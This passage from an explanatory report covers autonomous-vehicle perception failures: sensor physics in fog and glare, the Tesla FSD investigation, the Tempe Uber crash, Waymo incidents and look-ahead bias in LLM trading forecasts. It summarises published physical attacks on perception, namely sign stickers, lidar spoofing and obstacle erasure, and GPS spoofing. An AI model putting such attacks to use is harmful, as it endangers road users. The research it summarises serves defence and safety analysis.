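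Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) reports that as the road lighting increased, the Mazda braked harder for the mannequin in black but slowed less for the one in white.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the sensors may be inadequate or the detection algorithms too brittle. Too few training images of people in reflective strips could also explain the results, but the tests measured braking, not detection, so a system might have detected the mannequin and failed to brake because of its decision rules. Still, the Subaru's record shows that a car on sale in 2023 could handle nearly all of these conditions.

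### Whether detection gaps become collision gaps

The pedestrian fairness studies scored single images, but a car's cameras capture the same person many times as it approaches. Suppose a detector misses 20 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another in each frame. If misses were independent between frames, the probability of missing someone ten times in a row would be about 0.00001 per cent in the first group and 0.01 per cent in the second, so the detector would nearly always detect people from both groups in time. But misses tend to persist because a person's height and clothing stay the same from frame to frame, and in the worst case the full 20-point gap would remain.

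A gap in detection rates can also delay braking, even when the car does eventually detect the person. If the car waits for three successive detections before reacting, and frames are independent, it would wait an average of 4.8 frames for the first group and 9.1 for the second. At ten frames a second and 40 kilometres per hour, the car would travel almost 5 metres further before reacting to someone in the second group. Lidar could narrow the gap, since it does not need daylight.

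Kidd and Spivey cite earlier research in which automatic braking reduced police-reported pedestrian crashes by day but not at night. The fairness studies offer no comparable crash evidence of differences by age, sex or skin tone.

Unequal risk can also come from planning, where better detection would not fix it. Human drivers are known to yield differently depending on a pedestrian's race and sex, and *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) reports that language models making driving decisions can pick up this bias.

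### Missing failures and knowledge of the future

Market data often leaves out the cases that would have cost a trader most. Survivorship bias arises when a dataset covers only firms that still exist. Suppose the shares of ten firms fall by half. Seven then gain 30 per cent from the low point, and three go bankrupt, wiping out their shareholders. An investor who put equal sums into all ten at the low point would lose 9 per cent. A dataset built later from existing firms contains only the seven, so a network trained on it learns to predict a 30 per cent gain after a crash. Its errors will be concentrated in firms heading for bankruptcy, where a wrong purchase loses the most money.

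Look-ahead bias arises when a simulation uses information that was not available at the time, such as when a bot's noon trade is based on that day's closing price. Developers can avoid this by checking the date of each input, but language models make the problem harder because they may have memorised later events during training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose shares traded up roughly 318 per cent the day after news of a US government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. If a model trained on later text is given the original headline in a simulation and predicts a rise, nobody can tell whether the prediction came from the headline or from memorised text about the jump.

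*DatedGPT* (2026) measures the effect by comparing models trained only on text available before each test period with models also trained on later text. The table shows simulated returns, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), from trading on each model's interpretation of the news. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by how much returns fluctuate.

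| Model | Return without later text | Return with later text | Sharpe ratio without | Sharpe ratio with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT-4B | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| DatedGPT-instruct | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT-4B-FT | 5.9 | 9.7 | 0.86 | 1.46 |

Training on later text raised simulated returns by 10 to 64 per cent. The PIT models without look-ahead performed about equally well in every version after 2014, which is evidence against the explanation that newer text is simply better for training. Another family of models, ChronoGPT, predicted poorly overall and did not improve consistently with later text.

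The distortion can be much larger. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) developed a method that weakens a model's use of remembered outcomes without retraining it, and tested it on five models and the shares of five very large companies. For the most affected model, the average correction to simulated returns was −67.1 per cent. For 2025, which was too recent for the models to remember, the correction changed the average Sharpe ratio of the three larger models by no more than 0.10. This suggests that the method mostly removed memory and left real forecasting skill intact. The effect could be smaller for obscure companies, because models may remember such famous ones unusually well.

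Removing company names and dates from the text helps only partly, because a model may recognise an event from its other details. Testing only on events that happened after the model's training data ends removes the bias completely, but it leaves little data. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 ÷ √(years of data), so it takes about four years to distinguish a true ratio of 1 from zero with reasonable confidence. After six months the standard error is about 1.4, and live trading does not produce evidence any faster.

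## Weather, glare, noise and falsified sensor signals

Even a network trained on complete and balanced data depends on the signal from its sensors. Bad weather and poor light can destroy information in that signal, as when a low sun turns half the image white, and training cannot recover it. They can also make the input unfamiliar to the network, as when raindrops on the lens blur a pedestrian. Better training can help with this kind of distribution shift. People can also deliberately falsify the signal.

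### What each sensor loses

Camera images are noisier in darkness because light arrives as separate photons, whose number varies randomly. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N, which is 1 per cent for 10,000 photons and 10 per cent for 100. A pedestrian whose clothes are 5 per cent darker than the road therefore stands out at 10,000 photons per pixel, but at 100 the difference is smaller than the noise in any single pixel. Averaging over neighbouring pixels reduces the noise, which helps more with a nearby pedestrian, who covers thousands of pixels, than with a distant one. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves.

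Glare reduces contrast by adding stray light to the image. Suppose the road has a brightness of 100 and a pedestrian 60, so the pedestrian is 40 per cent darker. If a dirty windscreen scatters sunlight into the camera and adds 300 to both, the values become 400 and 360, and the pedestrian is only 10 per cent darker. If both values exceed the maximum a pixel can record, the camera records them as equal.

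Fog both removes and adds light. Its droplets scatter light from the object out of the camera's line of sight and scatter daylight into it. The contrast between an object and its background falls with distance according to

C = C0·exp(−βd),

where C0 is the contrast close up, d is the distance and β measures how strongly the fog scatters light. One common definition of visibility is the distance at which 2 per cent of the contrast remains, which makes β equal to 3.91 divided by the visibility. For a visibility of 100 metres, β is about 0.039 per metre, and an object 50 metres away keeps exp(−0.039 × 50), or about 14 per cent, of its contrast.

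Lidar light travels through the fog to the same object and back, so the exponent doubles and only about 2 per cent of the light remains.

| Distance | Contrast left for a camera | Lidar light left after the return trip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 68% | 46% |
| 25 m | 38% | 14% |
| 50 m | 14% | 2% |
| 75 m | 5% | 0.3% |
| 100 m | 2% | 0.04% |

Lidar is affected less than the lidar column suggests, because it can register very faint echoes of its own pulses, but the loss is still severe. Even in clear air, the echo from a large surface weakens with the square of the distance. A lidar that can just detect such a surface at 200 metres in clear air would detect it at only about 41 metres in this fog. A car that needs half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road must be travelling below about 65 kilometres per hour to stop within that distance. The car can therefore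 crash even when its perception works as well as physics allows, if the planner does not slow it down.

Droplets also reflect some laser light straight back, which can look like an object close to the car. A dust cloud behind a lorry can look like a wall. Filtering out weak, scattered echoes removes many of these false alarms but may also remove the echoes from a pedestrian in dark clothing. Drones have the same problem. Two Amazon delivery drones crashed in light rain in 2024 after their lidar gave false altitude readings. Lidar works in darkness, but direct sunlight adds background noise and shortens its range.

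Radar is the sensor least affected by fog and dust, because car radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet. Raindrops are closer to that size and weaken the signal more, but in heavy rain of 25 millimetres an hour, an object 100 metres away still returns about 60 per cent of its dry-weather echo. Radar picks up little detail, because a beam 1.5 degrees wide covers 2.6 metres at that distance, enough to merge a pedestrian with the parked car beside them. Echoes from bridges, signs and drain covers also resemble those from stopped vehicles, so many systems give stationary echoes less weight.

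Buildings disrupt satellite positioning far more than weather does. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite by timing a radio signal, so a signal that travels 30 metres further by bouncing off a tower can make the satellite seem up to 30 metres too far away, while a traffic lane is only about 3.5 metres wide. The signals are also easy to drown out because they are extremely faint after travelling more than 20,000 kilometres.

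### Testing detectors on degraded input

Researchers measure these effects by corrupting test images. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, added simulated noise, blur, snow, frost, fog and other defects to three image collections, one of street scenes. Standard detectors fell to between 30 and 60 per cent of their original performance. Training on images redrawn in the styles of paintings, which changes textures but keeps shapes, made the detectors more robust to many kinds of corruption. Since training cannot restore information missing from a corrupted image, part of the loss must have come from the detectors' unfamiliarity with such images.

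Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) extended the method to cameras and lidar together in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*. They applied 27 kinds of corruption to 24 detectors. Camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images, while detectors that combined cameras with lidar generally held up better. The most damaging corruptions overall involved motion, such as errors in compensating for the car's own movement, and can occur even in clear weather.

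Simulated fog is simpler than real fog, which comes in patches and wets the lens. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2020) drove more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe to collect real examples for *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*. They trained a network only on clear-weather data and designed it to rely less on any sensor that provided little information at that moment. In real fog and snow, it outperformed simpler ways of combining the sensors, so developers can make progress without labelled examples of every kind of bad weather.

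These benchmarks measure detection rather than driving, but in 2021 AAA, the US motoring association, tested complete cars by spraying water over the windscreen to imitate moderate to heavy rain. Cars with automatic emergency braking hit a stopped vehicle in 17 per cent of runs at 25 miles per hour and in 33 per cent at 35. Cars with lane-keeping assistance strayed out of their lane in 69 per cent of runs. The spray covered the windscreen and not the road, so loss of grip is unlikely to explain these failures. Newer systems may do better.

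### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

The most important real-world case is the US investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, and the version sold to car owners requires the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. It senses the road only with cameras. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 2024 that nearly all other companies developing self-driving cars also use radar and lasers. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that radar adds more noise than useful signal, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026).

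When Tesla made the change, it introduced degradation detection, software that checks whether the sensors still have good enough visibility. If they don't, the software should warn the driver.

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured.

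On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its Tesla investigation to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it either closes an investigation or presses for a recall. The upgraded investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million at the start, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not recognise common conditions impairing its cameras, or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes, and in each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

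In those additional crashes, FSD missed a vehicle, and the degradation detection software did not warn the driver in time that FSD might be missing things. The investigation concentrates on the second failure because the driver is the main protection against the first. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 109 metres to stop. If the warning comes one second before impact, the obstacle is only 30 metres away, and the car hits it before the driver starts to brake.

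Poor visibility is hard to recognise because thick fog that hides a stopped car can produce a smooth grey image, much like that of an empty road under a grey sky. Engineers face the same trade-off as in detecting pedestrians. A sensitive detector will warn drivers on many harmless hazy mornings, and they may learn to ignore it, while a less sensitive one will fail to warn them in some dangerous conditions.

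Tesla has updated the system's degradation detection since the crashes began. It started developing the update in late June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to the regulator. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes had the cars had it at the time, and an earlier warning does not guarantee that the driver would have stopped. NHTSA says it is concerned about the updated system as well as the original, and in March 2026 it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

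According to NHTSA's summary of the closed preliminary evaluation, Tesla also said in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" breakthrough eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed image, which could help because raw readings can record brightness in finer steps. An ordinary image has 256 brightness levels per colour, so a contrast of 2 per cent spans about five of them, while a raw reading with 4,096 levels would spread the same contrast over about 80. But raw readings cannot recover anything from a pixel that has already reached its maximum, or from an object whose contrast is smaller than the random variation in the light.

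The agency asked for far more detail on 2 July 2026. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 requests, which Tesla had to answer by 12 August or face penalties of up to $27,874 a day. Several of them go to the heart of the perception problem:

- how many training examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the degradation software had, and how many misses and false alarms it produced
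- how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, and then to alert the driver
- which changes Tesla made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they increased the number of misses
- why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime

The last change would make a correct detection less useful, because a driver not looking at the screen would hear nothing. The agency also suspects that some drivers did not know they had to step in. It asked Tesla whether 15 public statements were accurate, including Tesla's claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that FSD can operate in all conditions, in reply to a post with a video that described it as struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

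One request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA says it appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers that it almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects situations that cameras miss. That may be right, but the document is not public, and its title is weak evidence of its contents.

Tesla does not appear to have published an answer, and no recall or closure of the case had become public by early December 2026. The company may have replied in confidence, which the rules allow for business secrets. In November it began giving a new version, FSD V15, to early-access users. Tesla says V15 chooses more appropriate speeds in bad weather and has cut critical interventions 25-fold, but Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, points out that Tesla gave no starting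 figure. Slower driving in fog would be an improvement even if the cameras saw no further, because the car would need less distance to stop, as calculated above.

Nobody outside Tesla knows how far the cars drove in fog, so it is hard to estimate how often FSD fails in those conditions from nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures would need to be broken down by weather before anyone could compare FSD with human drivers in fog. The evidence is stronger that warnings came late or not at all in the crashes under review.

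### Altered road signs

Weather has no aim, but an attacker can look for the particular change that does the most damage. Networks are unusually exposed to this because of their lack of robustness to small changes, which a person reading the sign may barely notice. (Traders can falsify a bot's input too, for instance with fake news.)

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put stickers on a real stop sign, and a neural network misclassified it in 84.8 per cent of the video frames recorded from a moving car. They had trained the network themselves, and it only classified signs already cropped from the image, whereas a self-driving car also has to find the sign.

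In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee made a small change to a 35-mile-per-hour sign that caused the camera system in a 2016 Tesla to read the limit as 85, and the cruise control began to accelerate. McAfee found that a newer version of the camera did not misread the altered sign.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks on a range of commercial cars. Some worked every time against one function of one car, but most did not work on other cars, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many cars store a sign in memory once they have detected it. An alteration that hides a sign in 85 per cent of frames would hide it for ten independent frames in a row only about 20 per cent of the time. Storing signs also makes false ones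 more dangerous, because a single mistaken detection can be enough for the car to store one.

### False lidar returns

A lidar treats light that arrives at the right moment as an echo of its own pulse, so an outside laser can create points where there is no object. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) studied this using the perception software of Baidu's Apollo driving system. About 75 per cent of attempts made the software report a nonexistent obstacle just ahead. In simulation, the planner then made a moving car brake hard and kept a waiting car from setting off, as would be sensible if the obstacle were real.

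One defence is to check whether a detected car blocks the laser. A real car should leave an empty shadow behind it, but a false one often has genuine echoes behind or inside it. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) used such a check to cut the average success rate of their attack from about 80 per cent to 5.5 per cent. A network designed to use the same information cut it to about 2.3 per cent.

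That check looks for objects that should not be there, so it does much less against an attack that erases a real one. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024) tested nine lidar models in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. Some newer models vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, which makes it much harder to insert a convincing object, but interference could still remove real objects from the data of some of them. In 2025 the same group reported in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance* that they could hide an obstacle from a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour, with their equipment up to 110 metres away.

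These are still experiments with specialised equipment, and a car with working cameras and radar might detect the hidden obstacle anyway. But erasing a real obstacle is more worrying than adding a false one, because a false obstacle usually makes a car stop, while erasure lets it keep going.

### False satellite signals

Attacks on satellite positioning do not depend on a neural network. Jamming overwhelms the signal with noise, so the receiver usually reports that it has lost its position. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, and the receiver may report a wrong position without indicating any uncertainty.

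In 2012 a team from the University of Texas tested GPS spoofing on a small helicopter drone at White Sands in New Mexico. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues describe the test in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (2014). The drone was hovering when false signals indicated that it was rising. Its autopilot responded correctly to this false estimate by descending, and a safety pilot had to take over to keep the drone from hitting the ground.

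Cars usually depend less on satellites because they can compare their surroundings with a map. Still, the security company Regulus reported in 2019 that false satellite signals had made a Tesla on Autopilot slow down and leave a highway at the wrong place. Regulus sells protection against such attacks, so it had an interest in the result.

Combining several sensors only partly protects against false signals. A position filter can reject a satellite reading that suddenly disagrees with the motion sensors, but it may accept an error that grows slowly. It is also more vulnerable when its other sensors are uncertain, because it then gives the satellite signal more weight. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested the filter in Baidu's Apollo, which combines satellite positioning, lidar and motion sensors, on recordings from real drives. In simulated attacks lasting up to two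 minutes, false satellite signals shifted the estimated position far enough to send a car off the road in at least 97 per cent of cases, and into oncoming traffic in at least 91 per cent. These rates apply only if the attacker can keep following the car and track its position accurately, which would be hard in traffic.

Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellite navigation system has offered an authentication service that lets suitable receivers confirm that navigation data came from Galileo. This blocks simple forgeries, but an attacker may still be able to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them after a delay. Authentication also does not prevent jamming. A drone that navigates entirely by camera, like the racing drone in Abu Dhabi, is unaffected by replayed signals and jamming, but it has to cope with darkness and glare.

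## How perception errors become collisions in self-driving cars

A perception error, whether from missing training data, fog or a forged signal, causes a crash only if no step between the sensors and the brakes corrects it in time. If the detector misses an object in one frame, the tracker can assume that the object kept moving as before, which engineers call coasting. If the tracker deletes the object after several misses, or attaches a new detection to the wrong track, the prediction module loses the object's speed and direction. The planner may then choose a path that crosses the object's actual path. By the time a detection corrects the mistake, the car may be too close to stop.

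### From delay to impact speed

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and could first detect a stationary obstacle 50 metres ahead. The distance it needs to stop is

distance = v·t + v² ÷ (2a),

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. Braking alone takes 33.3 metres. With a delay of 0.5 seconds the car covers another 10 metres and stops 6.7 metres short of the obstacle. With a delay of 1 second it has only 30 metres left when it starts to brake, and it hits the obstacle at

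√(20² − 2 × 6 × 30) = √40 ≈ 6.3 metres per second.

| Delay | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10 m | Stops 6.7 m short |
| 0.8 s | 16 m | Stops 0.7 m short |
| 0.9 s | 18 m | Hits at 4.0 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 20 m | Hits at 6.3 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 30 m | Hits at 12.6 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 40 m | Hits at 16.7 m/s |

The longest safe delay is 0.83 seconds, and the impact speed rises quickly with longer delays. A braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres, so if it needs 1.3 metres more than it has, it hits the obstacle at 4 metres per second. In this example, the Autoware vehicle that He and Shi timed would stop safely with its average delay but hit the obstacle in the slowest one per cent of cases.

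### Repeated misses

If the car scans the road ten times a second, five misses in a row add half a second of delay. The car that stopped safely with a 0.5-second delay would then collide at 6.3 metres per second.

How often this happens depends on whether the misses are independent. For a detector with a 10 per cent miss rate, the probability of missing the obstacle in five given scans is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 if they are, or one approach in 100,000. If each miss instead has a 90 per cent chance of persisting into the next scan, the probability is

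0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.066,

or about one approach in 15. Both detectors miss 10 per cent of objects on average, so a test on single images would give them the same score. But a run of misses lasts 1.1 scans on average with the first detector and ten scans, a full second, with the second.

Random noise in a dark image causes misses that are fairly independent from frame to frame, but a dark coat or a raindrop on the lens tends to cause misses in many consecutive frames. A tracker can coast through missed frames by predicting the object's position, but only if the system detected the object before the misses began. A second type of sensor helps more, unless the same conditions also impair it.

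### The Tempe crash, second by second

A car can also hit someone it has repeatedly detected. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's final report reconstructs the crash from the system's log. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away and the car was travelling at about 20 metres per second.

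| Seconds before impact | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between next lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
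| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator takes the wheel at 17.4 m/s |

The car did slow slightly in the last seconds, but only because its route included a right turn ahead.

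The changing labels were a perception error, and the prediction software made them much more harmful. It used each label to assign the object a likely goal. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, and treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still extrapolate the motion of someone consistently labelled as a pedestrian, but the perception software never gave Herzberg that label.

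Whenever the label changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions. It then had to start estimating the object's motion again, because a single position gives no speed or direction. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 4.2 metres in three seconds, slightly more than the width of a lane on that road, so predicting that they would stay still could place them in the wrong lane. If the software had kept the positions, they would have shown something moving steadily towards the car's path, even if the labels were wrong.

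The car had its last good chance to stop about 1.5 seconds before impact. The logged speeds imply that it was then about 28 metres away and needed about 27 metres to stop at its maximum permitted braking of 7 metres per second squared, ignoring the time the brakes take to reach full force. But the software predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was, and planned to pass her on the right.

Three-tenths of a second later, that plan no longer worked. Uber had programmed the system to hold back for one second whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than its limit. During this "action suppression", the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when this second began. If braking within the limit still could not prevent a collision after that second, the system would not brake hard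 just to reduce the force of the impact.

By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, removing the wait alone would have meant the car hit Herzberg at about 15.5 metres per second instead of 17.4. A second limit allowed braking to increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Removing both limits would have allowed full permitted braking from the same moment and cut the impact speed to about 8 metres per second.

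The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes couldn't prioritise between two sets of commands. When Volvo simulated its system with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 4.5 metres per second in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, supports its results. A standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

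The operator was streaming a television show and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB's formal probable cause, quoted by The Nation Thailand, was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. That finding concerns the last safeguard, which the car needed because of the errors recorded in its log.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the crash data through a September 2018 version of the software. That version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 88 metres and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The result shows that the original sensor data contained enough information to avoid the collision. However, engineers who had studied the crash could be expected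 to pass this test, and the new version also included other changes.

### Needless braking

Uber introduced action suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. That was a reasonable concern. A car that checks for emergencies ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the car makes a needless emergency stop about every 28 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day makes 360 such stops a day.

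Braking for a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose two cars are travelling 15 metres apart at 20 metres per second, and the driver behind takes one second to react. If the front car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the driver behind then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first after three seconds, travelling 6 metres per second faster. If the front car stops braking after half a second, the driver behind still has more than 12 metres to match its speed.

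Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these rear-end crashes followed needless braking, and drivers also run into cars that have stopped for good reason.

A car can brake gently while it confirms that an obstacle is real, then brake fully once it is sure. In the earlier example, suppose the car takes 0.5 seconds to detect the obstacle and another 0.5 to confirm it. If it keeps its speed during the confirmation, it hits the obstacle at 6.3 metres per second. If it instead brakes at 2 metres per second squared during the confirmation, it stops with about 17 centimetres to spare. If the obstacle turns out to be a false alarm, the car has slowed by only 1 metre per second, which a driver behind can easily handle.

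After the crash, Uber stopped using action suppression and told the NTSB that hard braking for false emergencies had not increased. But Uber was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour (11 metres per second), so this is weak evidence about faster roads.

### A flooded road and a child near a school

Two incidents involving Waymo robotaxis in 2026 also show that detecting a hazard is not enough. On 20 April, an empty car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the recall report on NHTSA's website, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Entering such water can cause a vehicle to lose control. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on roads with higher speed limits.

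This looks mainly like a planning failure, since the perception system had reported the hazard and the car responded too weakly. But the recall report leaves the description of the cause blank, and omits how confident the system was that the water was impassable and whether it could judge the depth. Slowing down may be the right response to a shallow puddle, and the water's surface does not show how deep it is. Perception may therefore have given the planner too uncertain a warning, or the planner may have given a clear warning too little weight. Waymo named a similar weakness in its planner's priorities as one possible reason its cars entered closed freeway lanes.

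On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This interim remedy quickly narrowed the operational design domain, but it did not improve either step. It also depends on Waymo knowing where floods are likely, and a burst water main could flood a road in fine weather. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May.

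NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report released on 3 March, describes how an empty Waymo in Santa Monica braked but still struck a nine-year-old girl at about 8:30 in the morning on 23 January. The car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and was travelling at 17 mph in clear, dry weather. The speed limit was 25 mph, and a 15 mph zone had ended about 12 metres before the crash site.

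Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly through the gap between it and the vehicle ahead. The Waymo braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

The girl was crossing from the car's left, so an impact near the right headlight suggests she had almost cleared its path. Slightly earlier braking might have let her pass. But the report does not give the time the car first detected her, the time it began to brake or its speed at impact, and the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause. The perception system may have detected her late, or the queue may have hidden her until no car at that speed could have stopped in time.

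At 17 miles per hour, a car with a half-second delay and the braking used above needs 8.6 metres to stop. At 10 miles per hour it needs 3.9. If a child steps out 6 metres ahead, even perfect perception cannot prevent a collision at the higher speed, but driving more slowly beforehand can. NHTSA opened its own investigation into whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, with children and a crossing guard nearby (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The agency is also examining what the car did after impact, which had become a particular concern after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023.

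In its early account, NHTSA said the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, describes a queue of vehicles. The difference could matter because a car's planning software may estimate a different likelihood of someone stepping out in each case.

### Simulating imperfect perception

Researchers cannot tell from a few crashes how much each kind of error contributes to the overall risk, so they try to estimate it with perception error models. These models take the true positions of objects and add statistically realistic errors, without simulating the cameras and networks.

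*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used such a model to test cruise control behind another car. The simulated perception switched randomly between detecting and missing the car ahead, and its measurements were noisy. In the milder setting, perception worked for an average of 2 seconds and then failed for an average of 0.25 seconds, so it missed the car about 11 per cent of the time. In the severe setting, failures were just as short but came after an average of only 0.33 seconds, so perception missed the car about 43 per cent of the time.

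All four control methods kept a stable gap in the milder setting with the car ahead at constant speed. When misses were severe and the car ahead kept changing speed, three lost control of the gap, and collisions occurred after about 4 and 7 seconds. The fourth, which Yan and colleagues designed around the miss statistics, remained stable. During a miss, it stopped using the distance to the car ahead and focused on matching that car's speed.

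That strategy works only because the simulation still supplies a noisy estimate of relative speed during a miss. Uber's system in Tempe lost this information each time it changed the pedestrian's label, and a car that has never detected an obstacle has no speed to match. The simulated misses were also short. In the earlier example with 90 per cent persistence, they lasted a full second on average. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume the miss rates are known in advance, although these vary with weather, traffic and light. Their result is good evidence that a controller should allow for misses, but it doesn't show how many misses a real car can tolerate.

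*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) compares perception failures with planning failures in a simulated car. The car moves between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is travelling faster than 15 metres per second and whether it has to brake for a hazard. The timing of these changes comes from recordings of human drivers. The model treats the planner and the safety monitors that check it as one component, so a planning failure means that both have failed.

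Popov and colleagues conclude that safety depends very heavily on the planner. With a perfect planner and a 1-in-1,000 chance of missing each hazard, the probability of a serious accident over 9,100 hours, about a year of non-stop driving, was 0.1 per cent. With perfect perception and a planner failure rate of 0.00001, it was 1.2 per cent. When they combined both kinds of failure, the probability depended almost entirely on how often the planner failed to handle correctly detected hazards.

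The perception figure is a probability per hazard and the planner figure is a rate over time, so comparing them does not show which part is more reliable. The paper also describes the gap between the worst results as two orders of magnitude, but 1.2 per cent is only about 12 times 0.1 per cent.

The conclusion depends most on how often a miss leads to an accident. In fast driving between intersections, the model's rates add up to about 420 braking events an hour. Even at 100 an hour, 9,100 hours of driving would include 910,000 hazards and about 910 misses. The probability of any accident, serious or minor, over those hours was about 0.2 per cent, so only about one miss in 400,000 led to an accident. If one miss in 1,000 led to an accident, the expected number of accidents would be about 0.9, and perception errors would dominate the risk instead.

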